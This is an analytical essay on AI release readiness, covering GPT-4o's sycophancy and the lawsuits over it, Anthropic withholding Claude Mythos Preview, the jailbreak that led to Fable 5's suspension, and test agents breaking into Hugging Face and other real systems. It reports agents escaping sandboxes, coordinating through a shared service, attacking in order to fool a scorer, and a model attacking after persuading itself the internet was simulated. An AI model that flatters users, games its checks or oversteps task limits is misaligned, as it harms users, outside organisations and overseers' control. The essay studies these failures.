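OpenAI's automated tests before launch, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users', and people seemed to like it. But some of the experts who tried the model by hand felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style.

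None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI knew enough to look for it. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying how a chatbot mirrors its users and how people come to rely on it emotionally. The company had also taken part in a randomised trial of chatbots' psychosocial effects with the MIT Media Lab. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, links to the trial alongside the company's first account of the update. But OpenAI had not yet made its research part of the release process or turned what it knew into a test that could stop a launch.

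The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update. People would enjoy being told that a bad plan was good, so if a model is trained to earn more thumbs-up and the test then counts thumbs-up, the model will pass whether it has become more useful or just more flattering.

OpenAI released an update with good scores even though a few testers were uneasy about it, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is easy to criticise in hindsight, and a company that stopped every launch over a vague feeling would release very little. But delaying this update would have done almost no harm, because users already had a working version of GPT-4o and the testers could have spent another week finding out what felt wrong.

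### The new release rules

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if nobody could measure them exactly and users liked the new version. Previously it had used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

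The power to block a launch matters most, because it would have let the testers' doubts outweigh the A/B test. The volunteers are a weaker safeguard, because people who sign up to try a new chatbot may enjoy flattery as much as the A/B group did. OpenAI would therefore also have to ask them some weeks later how the chatbot's advice turned out.

Rolling back the April update also did not fully fix the model's sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version only as "more balanced", and it had no launch test for sycophancy when it released that version either.

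### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many paying customers objected, and OpenAI changed its mind within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). It restored the model for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had grown "genuinely attached" to GPT-4o and its people-pleasing style.

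OpenAI (2026) said it brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth. A novelist who complains about losing a familiar writing tool has an ordinary grievance, like anyone whose software loses a feature. The protest therefore shows that people valued GPT-4o, but not how many of them depended on it in a harmful way.

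OpenAI then tried to offer GPT-4o's warmth in newer models. It improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and let users choose a "Friendly" style or adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers were. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so that could still mean almost a million people. The share was presumably higher among paying subscribers, since they were the ones who had regained access to the model.

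OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Other companies could still build products on the model through the API after its retirement from ChatGPT.

OpenAI had replaced the April update in about a day, but it took six months from its first attempt to retire GPT-4o. The company had the same technical control both times. By August, people had used GPT-4o for fifteen months and built habits around it, which is the difficulty Collingridge described. A sudden withdrawal could harm anyone who depended on the model. OpenAI prepared better for the second attempt, giving fifteen days' notice with alternatives already in place.

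### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users whose conversations showed signs of serious distress or unusual attachment, but it didn't give the total number of users. The lawyers' petition printed with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) says OpenAI had claimed over 700 million weekly users that August, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave more than 900 million for the following February. The table uses these two totals to convert the percentages into numbers of people. Its last column shows how often two versions of GPT-5 gave the kind of answer OpenAI wanted in difficult test conversations.

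| Possible signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week | Desired answers, August and October versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000–630,000 | 27% and 92% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.05–1.35 million | 77% and 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.05–1.35 million | 50% and 97% |

To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, checked them with outside clinicians, and searched real conversations for matches. False alarms are a serious problem at such low rates, as they were for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. If the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who showed no sign of suicidal intent, then with 800 million users it would wrongly flag about 800,000 people a week, two-thirds of the 1.2 million that a rate of 0.15% implies. OpenAI acknowledged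 that it had to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. The system would also miss suicidal users who never told the chatbot how they felt.

The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The percentages describe conversations, not medical diagnoses. Many people would be suicidal or psychotic even if they had never used ChatGPT, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for people who don't use it. Lonely people may seek out a chatbot, or a chatbot may make people lonelier by taking the place of their friends, and a weekly count can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a warmer chatbot, a more neutral one or none, and follow them for months. The estimates also date from after GPT-5 became the default model, so they don't show how many people GPT-4o affected in April.

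The test scores show that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o before it knew how GPT-5 would do on a difficult mental health test. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. Yet the August version of GPT-5 gave a desired answer in only 27% of the new tests. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were difficult, so the score doesn't mean that the model failed 73% of distressed users. OpenAI's technical results compare versions dated 15 August and 3 October, so the improvement to 92% took about seven weeks.

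Some of this improvement may reflect training towards the same definitions OpenAI used for grading. In a more independent check, clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found between 39% and 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of their ratings, so even a well-designed test leaves room for dispute about what a good answer is.

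### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his life. OpenAI denies this. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the family's complaint quoted his chats selectively.

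Both sides can cite the 100 referrals, which show that ChatGPT told Adam Raine to get help but also suggest that its safeguards repeatedly detected the danger. The important question is what the chatbot wrote in the rest of those conversations, and whether OpenAI should have ended them or alerted someone. In February 2026 the company said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, who could be notified if the user might need support. Parents could already receive safety notifications about their teenagers.

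In November 2025 six adults and one teenager, or their families, filed seven more suits. According to Fortune (2025), four of the seven had died by suicide, and the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) also reports an allegation that the company limited safety testing. If these claims are true, the fault dates from the model's release in 2024, and the April rollback did not remove it. The plaintiffs also say that the model's memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms and constant availability encouraged dependence.

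On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court approved joint handling of twelve suits, including the Raines'. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the first eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50.

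A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. A judge refused to dismiss or pause it in April 2026 because the parallel state case would not settle every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on whether the chatbot caused the deaths.

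A lawsuit from October 2026 bears directly on OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that Bowen Wan's parents claim GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from epilepsy medicine over about 25 days and urged her to hide it from her doctors. She reportedly died on 12 February, one day before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was no longer available, but had not yet answered in court. If the allegations are true, Wan's death may have resulted partly from keeping an old model for users who liked it, though nobody knows whether a newer one would have advised her better.

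Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to build dependency. OpenAI's two accounts of April 2025 describe the flattery as an unintended result of training, which would not be deliberate manipulation. But a company can profit from a fault it did not plan, so the courts will need evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew and wanted.

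No court appears to have decided by late October 2026 whether GPT-4o was defective or caused any of these deaths. In suits over a mass shooting in Florida, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). If judges in the GPT-4o cases accepted that argument, claims based on defective design would be much harder to win.

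### Three diagnoses and three release decisions

People have blamed the model, its users and its developer for what happened with GPT-4o. Each diagnosis would have called for a different decision.

| What was unready | Release decision | What this would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The model, because training rewarded agreement | Keep the previous version until engineers have corrected the rewards | Any sycophancy in the previous version |
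| Some users, because they were ill, very young or isolated | Release the model with age checks, crisis support and limits for people at risk | People in distress whom the safeguards miss |
| The developer, because it had no test for sycophancy | Hold the update until a test exists, then try it on a small group for several weeks | Harms that nobody has thought to test for |

The model was plainly faulty in April, since OpenAI could remove the worst of the problem by restoring an older version. But the fault needed to be identified before launch, when OpenAI's staff had no way to measure it and no rule that let them act on their doubts. OpenAI's own lack of readiness therefore best explains why the update went out.

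The vulnerability of some users is a poor reason simply to delay a release. They would have been no less lonely or ill three months later, and among 500 million people some will always be in crisis. Under the human readiness scale, suiting such users would be a requirement for the product, just as the Stinger missile should have suited the soldiers who had to fire it. For a chatbot, that means testing it in long conversations with people who show signs of delusion or despair. It can also mean different rules for different users. By January 2026 OpenAI had introduced age prediction in most markets, partly to support a planned version of ChatGPT for adults, but age prediction does not identify vulnerable adults.

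A trial also has to be large enough to detect rare harms. If 0.15% of users normally show heightened attachment in a given week, a group of 1,000 would contain one or two of them, so even a doubling could easily be due to chance. A group of 100,000 would contain about 150, so a rise to 300 would be clear. But the trial would have harmed those extra 150 people. OpenAI would therefore need the volunteers' consent, a way to offer them help, and a preset threshold for ending the trial.

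## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld until software could be repaired

A trial with volunteers, which can reveal how a chatbot harms its users, would have been little help with Claude Mythos Preview because the likely victims were people who would never use the model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled humans. The company published a 244-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, capabilities and risks, but kept the model from general release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was Anthropic's first card for a model that customers could not buy. Anthropic wrote in the card that it withheld the model because of the model's "large increase in capabilities", and that its safety policy had not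 required it to do so.

### Why defenders got the model first

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to crash a computer, steal data or take control of it. All large programs contain mistakes, but few people have the skill to find the serious ones, so many remain undiscovered for years. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, where it had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model found another in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The developers have since repaired both.

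A cheap way to find such flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but attackers can use a flaw the day they find it. Defenders first have to write a repair, called a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every computer that runs the program. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone at once, attackers could have exploited flaws that defenders already knew about but had not yet fixed. Anthropic also expected other developers to have similar models before long, so withholding this one indefinitely would only have postponed the problem.

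Anthropic therefore limited access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The twelve launch organisations included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software could also use the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

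Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's assessment some independent support. Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model was also the first to complete both of the institute's simulations of this kind. Success in a simulation does not show that the model could do the same to a company whose staff notice the attack and respond.

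Anthropic judged both that society needed time to patch its software and that the model lacked adequate safeguards. It would release such a model generally only once safeguards could detect and block the most dangerous requests, and it planned to try the safeguards first on a less dangerous model. It did not promise a release once developers had repaired their software, so only progress on the safeguards would decide when the delay ended.

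### Where the repairs got stuck

Besides sharing the model, Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model produces a list of possible flaws. Staff at one of six outside security firms then try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, and write a report for the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write and publish a patch, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. Anthropic normally keeps the details of a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn about the flaw.

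The table shows how far the findings had progressed by May and by November. The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), which also counts flaws found by other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
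| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November, the security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the model's findings and confirmed that 94.2% were real. The model was less accurate at judging how serious a flaw was. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62.4%.

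The first queue formed at this review, which five out of six findings had not been through by November. By then, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them. Skipping the check shortens the first queue but lengthens the next one, because maintainers then have to identify the false alarms themselves.

Between May and November, maintainers received about 3,500 more reports of flaws and released 532 more patches, or roughly three a day. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix them all, even if nobody reported another flaw.

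In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and others were overloaded. Several maintainers had told the company they were short of people, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. The age of the reports no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only two in five of those flaws. Unannounced repairs mean that the true number of patches is higher, but it would take a great many to close the gap of more than 4,000 between reported and patched flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that many reported findings were duplicates. The company has since removed these from its totals, but the May figure may still include some.

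Five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings and only 202 repairs, or 0.8%. That percentage is a little unfair to Anthropic, because nobody had checked most of the findings and many were probably minor. A better measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched, which had reached 12% by November. This is still a poor result for a programme meant to get software repaired before attackers have similar tools.

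Companies that repair their own code were much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a product for scanning and repairing code, used a weaker Claude model to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Those flaws may have been easier, and the figure is Anthropic's own. Still, paid engineers working with the weaker model fixed more flaws than overworked volunteers working with the stronger one.

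This suggests that Anthropic first misallocated its funding. It offered up to 25 times as much in free use of a model that finds flaws as it donated to open-source groups, although people were soon scarcer than model use. Many partners also use the model to write patches. A reader commenting on the security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) was fairly certain that current models could not solve the overload. The commenter may be too pessimistic about writing patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust each one. Anthropic had begun to adjust by late May, when it announced a partnership to help maintainers process bug reports.

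Even a published patch protects only those who install it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The maintainers have fixed the library, but a device is safe only once its maker has adopted the new version and its owner has installed the update. Anthropic's dashboard does not track installations, so it does not show how many people the programme has protected.

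### How much time the delay bought

In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposed the idea of an adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare before a new capability becomes widely available. A single developer cannot extend this buffer for long, as OpenAI found when two students published a copy of GPT-2.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In results that the UK institute reported in May, GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to show that the models were equal, because a model that succeeds anywhere from 7% to 65% of the time could plausibly score 3 out of 10. But the result makes it unlikely that Anthropic was far ahead.

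GPT-5.5 runs on a company's computers, so OpenAI can block requests and close accounts. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model once criminals have downloaded it. In July, the institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap holds for Mythos Preview's abilities, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early August and early November 2026.

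How much time Anthropic's delay gave defenders depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The delay gave them 16 days if attackers could easily get round those safeguards, but if the safeguards on hosted models stopped nearly everyone, keeping the unprotected model from the public gave them four to seven months. The true figure is probably in between and differs between attackers, since a skilled group can work around restrictions that would stop an amateur. Defenders also had slightly more time than these figures, because Anthropic and many of its partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement.

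Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, so sixteen days would have been useful to a maintainer at the front of the queue. But most flaws waited much longer for someone to look at them. On 2 November, near the end of the longer estimate, Anthropic knew of patches for only one in eight of the flaws it had reported. The buffer was therefore probably too short to repair most of the open-source flaws, though it may have been long enough for some of the most important ones.

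A developer can also lose the buffer through carelessness, because withholding a model protects nobody if someone steals it. Anthropic's record that spring was not reassuring, although neither of its two leaks included the model itself. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft announcement of Mythos leaked through a badly configured publishing system. Anthropic then accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, according to Gizmodo.

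### Protection without a patch

People can use the buffer for more than patching. Bernardi and colleagues apply their three kinds of adaptation (avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage) to attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Withholding Mythos Preview was worthwhile mainly because it gave people time to make such preparations.

A hypothetical hospital with an unpatched flaw in its appointment system shows how the measures fit together. Better detection of intruders and agreements between countries to prosecute hackers may discourage an attack. If someone attacks anyway, a warning from another hospital or an AI system that monitors the network can help the staff stop it. If that fails, a spare system and a rehearsed repair plan let doctors keep treating patients. Most of these measures don't require the hospital to use Mythos Preview.

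Project Glasswing dealt almost entirely with defence, mostly by finding and patching software flaws. In May Anthropic also advised organisations to tighten their networks' default settings, require a second proof of identity at login and keep thorough logs. These old precautions are valuable because they work against flaws that nobody has found yet. They may be the most useful thing an organisation can do while it waits months for a patch. But nobody was responsible for making sure that hospitals or water companies took these precautions, and Anthropic's counts of flaws and patches cannot show whether they did.

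### General release after nine weeks

Anthropic released a newer model of this class to the public on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, which stayed restricted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company had moved from thinking that no existing safeguards were good enough to selling a public version. The public got Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use", while a small group of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

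By the time Anthropic released Fable 5, the safeguards had changed more than the software had. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later, so either the decisive tests succeeded in that week or the statement was already out of date. Maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported by late May.

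Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the most important safeguard, a set of misuse classifiers. These block clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because someone who gets just past the filter will usually reach only harmless material. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch, and testers spent thousands of hours trying to break them.

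Releasing Fable 5 this way was reasonable if the classifiers worked, since ordinary users gained a better model and attackers gained little. It also made safety depend on the safeguards instead of on society's readiness. If the safeguards failed, attackers could use the model to exploit thousands of known flaws that had not yet been fixed.

### The 18-day suspension

Three days after the launch, on the evening of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The government used export controls, which limit the technologies companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

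The reason was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, which a trusted partner had reported to the government. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies the partner as Amazon, whose cloud division was also a launch member of Glasswing. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

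Anthropic objected on the day of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which defenders ask of other models every day. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the single exploit, including an older and smaller one of its own, and all of them could produce it, so the jailbreak may have given attackers no new capability.

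Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. The company says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't easily judge it. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought better of the safeguards than the order implied.

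The order was also poorly suited to the problem. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, so a ban on foreigners would have left part of the danger in place even if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written. The ban interrupted defensive work, because Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, until the government let a group of US organisations use it again on 26 June. Many foreign partners were still waiting at the end of the month. The order did not cover other Anthropic models, so partners could presumably fall back on Mythos Preview.

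The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models.

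Anthropic expects people will always find some jailbreaks, so a government that recalls a model over any of them could never allow a release. Anthropic and several partners therefore began drafting a scale that rates each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since asking a model to fix a program takes little skill. The scale would be more credible if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

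Withholding Mythos Preview until software could be repaired worked, as Italy's block on ChatGPT did in 2023, because the developer hosted the model itself. Attackers will eventually be able to use an open-weight equivalent.

### Publicity and unequal access

Some critics thought Anthropic was advertising its model by calling it dangerous. Gizmodo compared the model with GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back when three of Anthropic's founders worked there. Anthropic also had a great deal to gain from looking powerful. It filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion.

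Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, replied that the two cases differ because OpenAI had acted on a vague fear, whereas Anthropic could point to a specific danger. The evidence supports him. Anthropic's warning was good publicity, but it was also largely true. Mozilla repaired real flaws in its browser, and outsiders can check some of Anthropic's other claims. For each flaw it is keeping secret, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. When it later releases the description, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that Anthropic has not altered it. This can prove that Anthropic knew about a flaw by a certain date, but not that the flaw was serious or that only Mythos Preview could have found it.

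Access to Mythos Preview gave large firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft an advantage, because they could search their own products for security flaws with a tool that smaller competitors could not buy. Anthropic defends this by saying it chose organisations whose software many others depend on, which is a good reason for a short head start. A small business with no security staff benefits more from Microsoft repairing Windows than from having access to the model.

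The defence works less well for software that the large firms don't make. A regional hospital or water company may run old, specialised programs that no launch partner has reason to examine. In a post on 2 June, Anthropic conceded that power, water and healthcare had been poorly represented at first, and added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. It estimated in the same post that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

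General release did not fully solve this problem, because Fable 5's classifiers block the vulnerability searches that small defenders would want to run. Defenders need a way to prove who they are. In October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives security professionals access with fewer restrictions, in three tiers according to their work. A hospital that employs a security specialist can apply, but other hospitals still have to rely on their suppliers to find flaws and send patches.

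## Test agents that broke into real systems: developers unready for their own models

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of what other people might do with it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, agents in the test broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a long task without a person directing each step. Most of the agents that broke in ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so delaying a release would not have prevented the attack.

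### How the agents got out

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to break in. OpenAI ran it without some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. However, all the agents could install software from a shared internal service, which had flaws of its own.

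In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the problem to May. An agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the shared service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed both problems around that time.

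On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. The next day agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

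From 11 to 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff discovered the link to their own agents only on 20 July, a day after another alarm, and told Hugging Face the same day.

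### What the agents wanted

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices studying the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use in a version with more safeguards.

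Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

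METR's account is more detailed than OpenAI's, which describes the test agents as looking for solutions online. However, the transcripts were so long that METR's investigators had to rely on other AI agents to read most of them. These AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture. The dates and the scale of the attack are more certain than the explanation of the test agents' motives.

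### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's first public disclosure, on 21 July, led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies the connection was open, so the models did not have to escape from anything.

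The three models behaved differently when they reached real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with the same name as its fictional target, recognised the company was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet was real, but then persuaded itself that everything was a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it realised its target was real.

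In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic changed its mind in September after rerunning the models from various points in the tests. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's restraint also looked partly like luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

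The same assessment disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the original search had missed. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months. Anthropic didn't detect the January incident for at least six months, and found it in August only because staff were gathering transcripts for METR.

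### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. In October it admitted that its response had not been good enough.

OpenAI therefore took at least ten days to give notice after discovering the access, and as many as forty if it made the discovery at the start of August. Anthropic contacted the first three organisations three days after identifying the incidents, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. Prompt notice matters because an organisation that does not know about a break-in can't change its passwords or check what the intruder saw.

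### Five kinds of failure

The table sorts these failures by what went wrong and who could have prevented it.

| Failure | Example | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's conduct | Agents attacked systems that they knew were outside their task | A better model |
| Isolation of the test | OpenAI's agents shared a service with hidden flaws, and Anthropic's tests had an open internet connection | Better engineering, although a better model would have made these gaps harmless |
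| Monitoring | Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had finished | A better organisation |
| Staff procedure | OpenAI let a run continue after the alarm on 27 June | A better organisation |
| Notice to those affected | OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal | A better organisation |

The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations Anthropic's models attacked would not have happened if the models had reliably stopped at the limits of their tasks, even with everything else that went wrong. But a developer runs such tests partly because it does not yet know how the model will behave, so it can't rely on good behaviour to keep the test safe. Its engineers have to assume the model will behave badly and build more than one barrier.

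Isolating test agents was harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI's agents found flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and no company can promise that its software has none. Anthropic and Irregular only had to check whether the internet connection was closed. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

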